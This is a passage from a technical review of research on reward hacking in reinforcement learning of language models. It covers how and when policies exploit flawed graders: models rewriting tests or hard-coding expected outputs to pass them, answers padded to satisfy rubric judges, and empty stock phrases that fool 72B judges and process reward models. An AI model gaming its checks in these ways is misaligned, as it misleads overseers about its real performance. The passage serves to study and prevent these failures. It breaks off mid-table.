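To test this, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to multiply two digits from 2 to 9. There are 64 such problems. The model had about 100,000 weights and could give any of 100 two-digit answers, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every answer at every step.

For each of the 64 problems, the grader accepted the correct answer and one of the 99 possible wrong answers. In one version, every problem had a different accepted wrong answer. In others, groups of problems shared one, and in the last version all 64 did. Because the grader accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem throughout, an ordinary audit would have found the same false-positive rate in every version.

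The starting model got 44% of the problems right. Its hack fraction, which is the hacked share averaged across problems, was 0.128. After 400 training steps, the averages over ten runs were:

| Problems that share an accepted wrong answer | Hack fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 0.025 | 97.4% |
| All 64 | 0.160 | 84.0% |

Training clearly suppressed the wrong answers that worked on only one problem. Whether it amplified the shared wrong answer is less clear, because the standard error on 0.160 is 0.050, so the result is compatible with no change from 0.128. The runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of only 0.11.

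As a control, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the transformer, so that training on one problem could not affect another. With separate copies, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference. Even when all 64 problems shared one, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 95.9%. This is good evidence that the effect comes from shared weights.

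In the main experiment, the starting models had learned the accepted wrong answers from demonstrations, so changing which problems shared an answer also changed the starting model. As another control, the researchers built one starting model per run that gave a particular wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and varied only where the grader accepted it. Training suppressed that answer even when the grader accepted it on half of the problems. This fits the formula, because the pass rate rises well above one half during training.

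### The learning rate decides whether the exploit spreads

The learning rate sets the size of each update. For the main results, Li and colleagues cautiously chose the smallest rate that brought the training reward to within 0.001 of the best. Other rates gave very different outcomes. The table shows the average change in the hack fraction from its starting value.

| Learning rate | Wrong answer accepted on one problem | Wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
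|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |

At every rate in the table, exploits that worked on every problem did better than exploits that worked on only one. Whether an exploit became more or less common than at the start depended on the rate, and a theory that assumes infinitely small steps can't explain that dependence. The training reward was not a warning sign, because it was almost perfect at all three higher rates when the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every problem.

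Two other training methods amplified the shared exploit more clearly. With GRPO, the hack fraction rose by 0.66 when all the problems shared the same wrong answer and fell by 0.10 when each problem had a different one. With plain gradient descent, the shared wrong answer eventually replaced every correct answer.

A KL penalty pulled the mix of accepted answers back towards the starting model's, as the reweighting formula predicts. This did harm where training alone would have suppressed the exploit. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, a strong penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

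These results may not carry over to language models that reason. In the multiplication model, an update towards the correct answer on one problem did little to help the model answer others correctly, while updates towards the shared wrong answer reinforced one another. A language model that works through sums step by step uses similar steps on many problems, so its correct solutions should reinforce one another too. This may be why the phrase "let me verify" disappeared in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, even though their checker accepted any response that contained it.

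An exploit can still displace the correct strategy in a language model, however. Moya and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always earned the reward. The model first learned from demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Both strategies carried over from prompt to prompt, but copying probably prevailed because it was much easier.

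### Two repairs with the same audit score

Errors that contribute equally to a grader's false-positive rate can differ greatly in importance. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a grader that accepted two wrong answers to each multiplication problem, one that was the same for all the problems and one that was different for each. They compared two repairs, one that made the grader reject the shared wrong answer and one that made it reject all the separate ones. Each repair removed 64 accepted combinations of problem and wrong answer, so both reduced the grader's error count by the same amount.

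At the lower of two learning rates, accuracy after training was 98.7% with the shared error removed and 90.9% with the separate errors removed. At the higher rate, the difference was 38 percentage points. The training reward stayed above 97% of its maximum in every case.

Part of the difference did not come from shared weights, because a control policy with separate weights for each problem also showed a gap of 6 points. If the two effects add up, sharing accounts for about 32 of the 38 points at the higher learning rate, but only about 2 of the 8 at the lower one, and those 2 could be noise. So the advantage of repairing shared errors also depends on the learning rate. It still makes sense to look first for errors that the policy already makes on many prompts, since they can do damage far out of proportion to their number.

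### Inherited or amplified?

Some studies suggest that a policy merely inherits its hacking from its starting model, while others suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies it. Both can be true if "inherited" means that the starting model already produced the exploit sometimes, but not if it means that training leaves the mixture of accepted responses unchanged.

Zhang's study of leaky unit tests is the best evidence for inheritance in the stronger sense. In its main experiment, which lasted 400 steps, suspect programs stayed at 15% of those rewarded. That may have been too short for growth to appear, so Zhang registered in advance what would count as growth and then trained two other model families for 800 steps, with three runs per family for each set of tests.

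The main measure was the share of groups in which every rewarded program was suspect. In such a group, training reinforces only suspect programs. None of the 12 runs showed a statistically clear rise in this share, and the share of rewarded programs that were suspect didn't clearly rise in either family.

For one family, based on a DeepSeek coding model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 percentage points over the full run, so the result is fairly strong evidence against substantial growth. The other family, based on a Llama model, gives much weaker evidence, because the test would have missed a four-point rise 63% of the time. All these runs used the same 250 tasks as before.

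Samples from the untrained models support the idea that the errors predate training. Zhang looked at 11 persistent sources of suspect programs, each with a characteristic wrong output. For nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' suspect programs as among the trained models'. No single program became dominant, either. In the largest source, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different.

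Training had many chances to amplify these errors. In the original runs, every accepted program was suspect in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program. Two features of the tasks may explain why the errors didn't spread.

A wrong program for one task is usually useless for another, so the policy is unlikely to write it there. Training on other tasks then makes the program neither more nor less likely. This could also explain why the errors persisted, whereas training suppressed the narrow exploits of the multiplication model, which sometimes gave the same wrong answer on problems where the grader rejected it.

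The tasks also divided fairly sharply into leaky and clean ones. Suspect programs made up 46% of the rewarded programs on tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, and 2% on the rest. On the leakiest tasks, most groups with mixed rewards contained no sound program. The hacked share q changes at q(1 − q) times the rate of z, and this factor is 25 times smaller when q is 1% or 99% than when it is 50%. The mixture therefore has little room to change on tasks near either extreme.

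The leaky tests inflated the training reward. A policy trained on them earned 8.4 percentage points more reward than one trained on the stricter tests, but the two scored almost the same on new tasks. Zhang's results therefore show a steady measurement error more than a growing tendency to exploit the tests.

### When a little contamination is enough

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found strong amplification of exploitation. The policy is given an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine a few numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that any solution passes. The training reward depends on the edited test, but the researchers can check exactly whether the policy solved the original puzzle.

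The researchers trained eight models directly with GRPO. Two learned to hack, and the other six mostly got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before training them with GRPO. They kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data, but o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As a result, about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples were hacks.

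The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at first, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. By Gupta and Joshi's count, two of the six previously safe models now hacked heavily. A small amount of contamination can therefore be enough to lead to heavy hacking in some models, but not in all.

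Contaminated fine-tuning data contributed to hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other countermeasure they tried. Fine-tuning also affected the form of the exploit. The contaminated model almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target.

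In the contaminated models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the true success rate fell as hacking rose sharply. Reweighting can't fully explain that fall, because it never makes accepted correct solutions less common. In the two models that hacked without fine-tuning, the true success rate only levelled off, which reweighting could explain.

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each time, varying the percentage that contained hacks. A higher percentage generally made hacking start earlier. Llama-3.2-3B's final hacking rate was about 80% whether hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples. Qwen2.5-3B's rate levelled off at about 19% with 5% hacks and at around half with more.

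This resembles Moya and colleagues' finding that the starting share matters, but it doesn't demonstrate a threshold. The same Qwen model had reached a hacking rate of about 60% without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on 5% hacks apparently reduced its hacking. The other 95% probably made it better at solving the puzzles, which would have lowered the share of hacks among its accepted responses. If so, the number of hacks in the data matters less than how they compare with the correct solutions the model can produce.

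*Right in the Right Way* (2026) later reported a similar result using *Countdown-Code*. Hacks appeared in 10% of the demonstrations, and a policy trained only on the faulty reward quickly learned to exploit it.

### What separates the two results

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting studies by asking whether the policy can learn to trigger the grader's error. This explanation fits random errors well but Zhang's errors less well, because the policies regularly produced the faulty programs from the start, although they couldn't use them on other tasks.

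Li and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation, which is that each faulty program works on only one task, whereas rewriting the test works on every puzzle. The exploit in *Countdown-Code* therefore doesn't fail on any prompt, and each success can make the model more likely to use it on others. The tendency to exploit tests also carried over to a different programming benchmark. Of the solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests there, 3% were hacks before any of this training and 38% were afterwards. On this benchmark, the trained model hard-coded the expected outputs instead of rewriting the test.

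This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and fine-tuning. Rewriting a test might spread simply because it is much easier than solving the puzzle. A widely applicable exploit also doesn't necessarily spread, since Llama-3.1-8B could have rewritten the test on every puzzle but didn't.

On present evidence, neither side of the dispute is right in general. Training can leave the mixture of accepted responses nearly unchanged when errors are specific to particular tasks, but it can change the mixture drastically when one exploit works on all tasks and the policy already produces it occasionally. Nobody has yet calculated Li and colleagues' weighted share of accepting prompts for a real language model. Li and colleagues propose calculating it first for the responses that Zhang released, which would show whether their formula correctly predicts that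 those errors neither spread nor fade.

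## Does a more accurate grader prevent exploitation?

A more accurate grader usually leaves a policy less to exploit, but high accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't guarantee that training will go well. In one comparison, replacing a weak judge with a stronger one stopped the growth in wrongly credited answers. In another experiment, a policy learned to satisfy a 72-billion-parameter judge with phrases that only introduced a solution, even though the judge had judged 94% of answers correctly in a standard test.

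### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubric rewards, changing only the judge between runs. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a cheap OpenAI model. It agreed with the majority of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on 92% in both fields. Most of the weak judge's errors gave credit that the majority refused. It wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% and wrongly refused 4.4%.

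To follow hacking during training, the researchers defined an *exploitation rate*:

1. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test questions.
2. The training judge marks each rubric criterion as met or not met.
3. A criterion is newly credited if the judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint.
4. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by their points, that all three panel models reject.

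If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight, and the panel unanimously rejects four and splits on two more, the rate is 40%.

| Judge during training | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Mahmoud and colleagues write that training produced more errors of the same kinds, so the number of mistakes apparently grew along with the exploitation rate. The rate can rise without more mistakes. If 39 of 100 newly credited criteria are wrong early on, and 39 of 60 are wrong later because the policy has run out of real improvements, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. The 14B and 32B policies earned higher panel scores than the 7B policy, but their exploitation rates in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

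Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, graded here by GPT-4.1. The untrained policy scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end. The paper reports that the weak-judge run lost a quarter of its gain, but by these scores the loss was about a fifth. The exploited policy was still much better than the untrained one. Each judge was used in only one run, so some of the decline could be chance.

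Some of the remaining errors counted against the strong judge may be the panel's. The researchers compared all the graders with human experts, using a score that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 and the strong judge scored 80, so the strong judge was about as accurate as the models checking it, at least on the answers in that test, which older GPT-4 models had written. The weak judge scored only four to six points lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, yet exploitation grew in the runs that used it and not in the runs that used the strong judge.

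### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain why the judge had wrongly credited each of 53,447 criteria, then sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

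The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. These policies seem to have produced more answers that were nearly good enough, which the weak judge could not distinguish from good ones. They apparently did not settle on a single trick the way Huang and colleagues' policy did with its curly bracket.

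Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This difference in average log-probability per token is the *self-internalization gap*. It shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric.

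Within each run, changes in this gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With a weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Developers could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, although the benefit was small in the medical runs. There, the checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13% below the panel score's peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below it for the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

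### A better judge can't repair the rubric

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy's answers before and after it was trained with the strong medical judge. The panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

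On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up only 9%. A policy could therefore gain points by adding material and lose few if some of it was false. The researchers call the link between the rubrics' weighting and these changes a correlation, because they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

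The instructions to the rubric-free judges may have exaggerated the result because they favoured the original policy's style. Under these instructions, a response listing many items with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. On HealthBench questions, where the answers lengthened less, the judges preferred the original policy's answers in only about 57% of the cases with a clear winner.

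A more accurate judge still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But even a perfectly accurate judge can't penalise something the rubric doesn't mention.

### Errors measured against an exact oracle

All the results on rubrics depend on judgments from other language models. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this in their experiments with access rules, where a policy explains why the rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data, which gives 124,416 combinations. A program can check every combination to find the smallest sets of features that are enough to determine a decision.

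The true reward is based on precision, P, the share of cited features that matter, and recall, R, the share of the needed features that the explanation cites. Apart from small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, it equals

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The researchers then built seven kinds of flawed grader and measured each one's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true rewards differ, counting a tie as half an error. Selection error matters because GRPO learns from comparisons within a group.

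Suppose a decision depends on two features. One explanation cites just one of them, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its true reward is 0.67. Another cites both, plus six irrelevant features, so its precision is 0.25, its recall is 1 and its true reward is 0.4. A "sufficiency" grader checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so it gives the second explanation full marks and the first a lower score, which counts as one selection error.

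A grader is *optimistic* if it overrates explanations on average and *pessimistic* if it underrates them. The table shows both properties and the true reward after 150 steps of training. The policy's true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| Grader | Selection error | Average overrating | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
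| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Lacks one access rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
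| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The policies added irrelevant features to their explanations when the grader rewarded sufficiency or recall, because neither reward included a penalty for them. The explanations became slightly shorter even as they cited more features, so checking their length would not have revealed the problem.

The grader that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage than either of these. Its rewards saturated, so most groups gave the policy no training signal.

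Random misreading weakened the training signal. When the grader misreads each feature 15% of the time, about 80% of explanations have at least one of their ten features misread, and the policy ended up worse than it had started. Egashira and colleagues found less harm from random errors in arithmetic. The result also depends on the optimiser. In an earlier version of the experiment, with larger updates and no limit on their size, the same level of noise reduced the true reward to 0.083. Even the policy trained against the exact grader fell to 0.401 in one of those runs.

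Three graders did little or no harm. The one that lacked an access rule underrated the policy trained against it by more than 0.3, but it still ranked explanations almost correctly. The language-model grader initially scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. But they had also measured the grader's selection error, which was low, and the policy ended up performing as well as those trained on the exact reward.

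### Are optimistic graders worse?

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact grader:

damage ≈ k × selection error × share of steps that updated the policy.

The constant k was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, 55% of the steps updated the policy, so the formula gives damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.55, or 0.21, compared with the actual 0.204.

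The table only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that developers should prefer a pessimistic grader if they must choose. Sufficiency, recall and 15% random misreading all had selection errors of about 0.2 and did roughly the same damage, between 0.18 and 0.23. The optimistic graders look worse only after the formula adjusts for their many wasted steps. A better reason to prefer pessimistic errors is that they are easier to notice. The noisy grader's own score was low at the end of training, whereas the sufficiency grader's was almost perfect.

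The replication, which used different software and two base models, found the same pattern, but the effects were smaller. Training on sufficiency did harm in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The harm ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The constants in the formula fell to 0.565 and 0.175, and their ratio could plausibly be anything from 1 to 10. Changing the numerical precision, the number of trainable weights and the length of training did not explain the difference. The distinction between saturation and padding also became less clear, because one policy trained only on decisions lost as much true reward as the matching policy trained on sufficiency.

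Another result suggests that a model needs some skill to exploit a grader. Sufficiency did almost no damage (0.017) to a weakly prepared version of Phi-3.5-mini, but the damage rose to 0.087 after more preparatory fine-tuning.

Selection error is a useful measure, but it depends on which explanations are tested. The researchers wrote six types, one of which cited every feature. Without that type, the sufficiency grader would have looked much safer.

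### A 72B judge that accepted empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure with a much larger grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which saw the question, a reference answer and the policy's response. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the outputs became the same phrase.

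Zhao and colleagues then tested many judges on questions from five datasets, using ten empty responses that included a blank space, punctuation marks and phrases of this kind. The table compares the results with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of human-checked verdicts on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
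|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Multi-sub RM, 7B | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| general-verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

Five judges are all 94% to 96% accurate, but the share of empty responses they accept ranges from 1% to 67%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's best models would perform.

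Model size doesn't explain the differences either. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts barely agreed with any other grader's. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues offer only a preliminary explanation for this pattern.

Multi-sub RM learned to grade from 160,000 verdicts by the 72B model and ended up slightly more accurate than that model and far harder to exploit. It was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary answers, which reduced its acceptance of empty ones from 12.6% to 1.1%. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on Huang and colleagues' 1.5B verifier. One possible reason for the difference is that Multi-sub RM gives its verdict without written reasoning.

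In this test, when judges reasoned in writing before deciding and took a majority vote over five attempts, the 72B model's average acceptance fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7B model's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Changing the prompt made a bigger difference. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and showed the 72B judge only the response and the reference answer, it accepted 2.8% of empty responses on the MATH dataset, down from 78.7%. On school arithmetic, acceptance fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question tends to check whether the reference answer solves it and neglects the response. On general questions, acceptance fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one dataset, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another.

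Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was given the question, but the untuned model was not. This difference may therefore also have made the fine-tuned verifier easier to exploit.

### A stress test that missed the exploit

Process reward models check a solution step by step, which might seem to prevent them from rewarding an empty one. *Reward Under Attack*, a 2026 ICML paper, ran increasingly demanding tests on these models and then trained policies against two of them. One, Skywork-1.5B, estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and its reward is the estimate at the last step. The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for mistakes, and its reward is the lowest score of any step.

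On fixed solutions, the Qwen grader was good at detecting errors. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer matched lowered the score it gave by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.45 for a 7B version of Skywork. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score by 0.78 for Qwen and 0.15 for Skywork. But deleting the question lowered the Qwen grader's score by only 0.07.

In the next test, an algorithm searched for up to 100 tokens that would raise the score of a wrong solution. It raised the average score from Skywork-1.5B from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens also raised scores on problems outside the search. The algorithm failed against the Qwen grader. The paper concludes that this grader resists the attack entirely, but the evidence is weak. The search used eight solutions and ended with a score of 0.44, below the 0.66 those solutions received with no added tokens,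 so the search itself may have worked poorly.

The researchers then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, the competition mathematics exam.

| Grader | Training reward | Accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | never above 3–4% | Elaborate but wrong solutions |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | reached 1.0 within 100 steps | fell to 0% | One sentence promising to solve the problem |

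The policy trained against the Qwen grader failed more completely, even though that grader had resisted the search. The search could only add text to a wrong solution, and because the Qwen grader uses the lowest step score, the faulty step would still set the score. The policy could leave out the solution and write a single sentence instead. That sentence contained no mathematical mistake, so its lowest step score was perfect.

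With Skywork, the researchers tested how much of the reward came from style by rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Little of the remaining 57% can have come from better mathematics, because accuracy hardly improved.

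The accuracy figures make the damage look larger than it was, because this small policy could solve almost none of the problems to begin with. They mainly show that a policy can earn nearly perfect rewards without learning anything. Gupta and Joshi cite a clearer loss in *VeriGate* (2026), where accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model supplied the reward.

### Which property predicts trouble?

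Accuracy on a fixed test set is informative when a grader's errors are common and ordinary. The weak rubric judge was wrong about roughly a fifth of the criteria, so its policy constantly encountered exploitable mistakes, and a more accurate judge removed most of them. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in VerifyBench's own training runs, where judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse and judges with 92% or more improved it. But Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, and the policy trained against it collapsed. A trigger that almost never appears among the test answers barely affects the accuracy score.

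Above a certain level, extra accuracy may also bring little benefit. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Developers also cannot rely on a larger model to avoid blind spots. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with pairs of good and manipulated responses. The models preferred the good response 68% to 84% of the time overall, but one did so only 21% of the time for one type of manipulation. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on most types.

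A policy can exploit only the responses that a grader overrates, so the direction of the grader's errors matters. But the average direction can hide the overrated responses. The Qwen process reward model scored mathematical mistakes harshly but still gave full marks to an empty promise. Conversely, the grader that confused related features scored slightly too high on average, but policies trained against it finished close to those trained on the exact reward.

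Whether the policy can reach a trigger explains more of the results than the grader's accuracy does. Zhao and colleagues found that general-verifier accepted one stock introductory phrase on 87% of AIME problems, but Huang and colleagues' policy never exploited that grader. In their setup, the grader saw only the extracted final answer, where a policy is unlikely to put such a phrase. Egashira and colleagues also found that a trigger had no effect on a policy that never wrote it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that whether the policy can reach a trigger matters more than the grader's error rate.

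Reach is also the hardest of these properties to measure in advance. If the starting policy produces a trigger once in a million responses, a check of 10,000 responses has only a 1% chance of including it, but a long training run will probably come across it. *Reward Under Attack* therefore recommends a trial run of reinforcement learning before anyone relies on a grader. A grader that holds up in one trial could still fail in another, though. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), five of ten runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly onto empty answers.

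## Does retraining the grader on the policy's outputs help or hurt?

Retraining a grader on the policy's latest responses can correct the errors the policy is exploiting, as long as the new labels come from a source that doesn't share those errors. Even with truthful labels, a grader that is too simple to represent what people want can leave the policy stuck at mediocre responses. If the labels come from the policy's own judgements, training tends to end with high rewards and low accuracy.

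### Why fresh labels should help

A frozen grader never gets labels for the responses that the policy's training has made common. Gupta and Joshi cite an example from PRIME, a method for training with process rewards, in which a process reward model trained in advance became less accurate as the policy's reinforcement learning went on. Retraining gives the grader labels for the responses the policy now produces. Suppose a policy starts answering maths problems with a curly bracket, a response that probably nobody would have thought to label beforehand. Brackets will then appear in the next batch of training data, a labeller will mark them wrong, and the grader can learn to reject them.

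Developers who train reward models on human preferences often work in rounds. They collect labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and train the policy against the new version. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold-standard reward model in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation shrank from one round to the next as the reward models matched the gold standard more closely. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared.

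Restarting the policy from the original base model in each round was the most robust choice, presumably because a fresh policy hasn't learned the previous round's exploits. However, restarting leaves less room for optimisation.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, retrained the grader at every step. They trained a single four-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs. Real test cases supplied the labels for both tasks. For each problem, the model wrote four programs and made four comparisons. A second version learned to score pairs of programs that the model had written before training.

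After training, each model wrote a set of programs for every test problem and used its own comparisons to pick one. The model that had practised on fresh programs did better on all three coding benchmarks. This score depends on both the quality of the programs and the choice between them, so it doesn't prove that the grading was better. Joint training did improve the programs, raising first-attempt success on the three benchmarks by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points compared with a model trained only to write them.

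In these runs, the programs' rewards came from the test cases and never from the model's comparisons. The results therefore suggest that fresh data makes a better grader, but they don't show whether a policy would exploit that grader if the grader supplied the reward.

### A game between the policy and the reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the usual procedure ignores half of what the policy does. They treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds:

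1. The policy is the leader. Its weights determine which responses go into the reward model's training data.
2. The reward model is the follower. Its new weights are whichever ones fit those responses best.
3. A change in the policy therefore affects its reward in two ways. It changes the responses, and it changes the reward model that will score them.
4. Standard algorithms take only the first effect into account, because they treat the reward model as fixed while the policy trains.

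To calculate the second effect, the paper uses *influence functions*, a tool from statistics. Imagine giving one response slightly more weight in the reward model's training data and then refitting the model. The influence function describes how the fitted weights would move. It equals

−H⁻¹ × (gradient of the model's error on that response),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The gradient gives the pull of the one response, and H accounts for the resistance of all the other data.

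Now let g be the direction in which the reward model's weights would have to move to raise the policy's average score fastest. A policy that took both effects into account would maximise an *effective reward*:

effective reward = current reward + g · influence.

The second term is positive if retraining on the response would raise the scores that the policy gets on average.

This might seem to encourage the policy to corrupt its grader, but with truthful labels it can do the opposite. If we count only the effect on the response's own score, and the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the second term is proportional to

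−(current score − true value).

Retraining will lower the score of an overrated response, so a policy that accounts for future retraining would value that response less and an underrated one more. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy would correct itself.

The full formula doesn't guarantee this, because a response can also change the scores of other responses. A policy could write a few excellent essays in an unusual style to make the retrained model overrate every essay in that style. Even with foresight, the policy still maximises the reward model's score rather than the true value.

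### If the labels are truthful, why doesn't retraining repair the error?

Gauthier and colleagues call what happens without foresight *alignment collapse*. The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting data "reinforces the very errors" the policy exploits. It is hard to see how this could happen with truthful labels, since retraining should lower an overrated response's score if a labeller correctly marks it as bad.

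An appendix to the paper gives a more plausible account, in which the reward model does correct the error, but by then the policy has moved on to another one. Nothing in this process reinforces the original error.

Limited capacity explains more of the problem. In the paper's simplest experiment, a response is a list of numbers, and the reward model is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The true value peaks at one response and falls off in every direction. A linear model can't represent a peak, because along any line its score can only keep rising, keep falling, or stay constant.

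The effect is easiest to see along a single line. With the paper's settings, the ideal response is at a distance of about 3.5, where the true value is 10. A penalty on distance stands in for the KL penalty. The outcomes below leave out the random noise in the reward model's starting weights and assume the policy responds optimally at every round.

| Reward model | Distance where the policy settles | Reward model's score | True value |
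|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at its starting weights | 8.7 | 15.0 | almost 0 |
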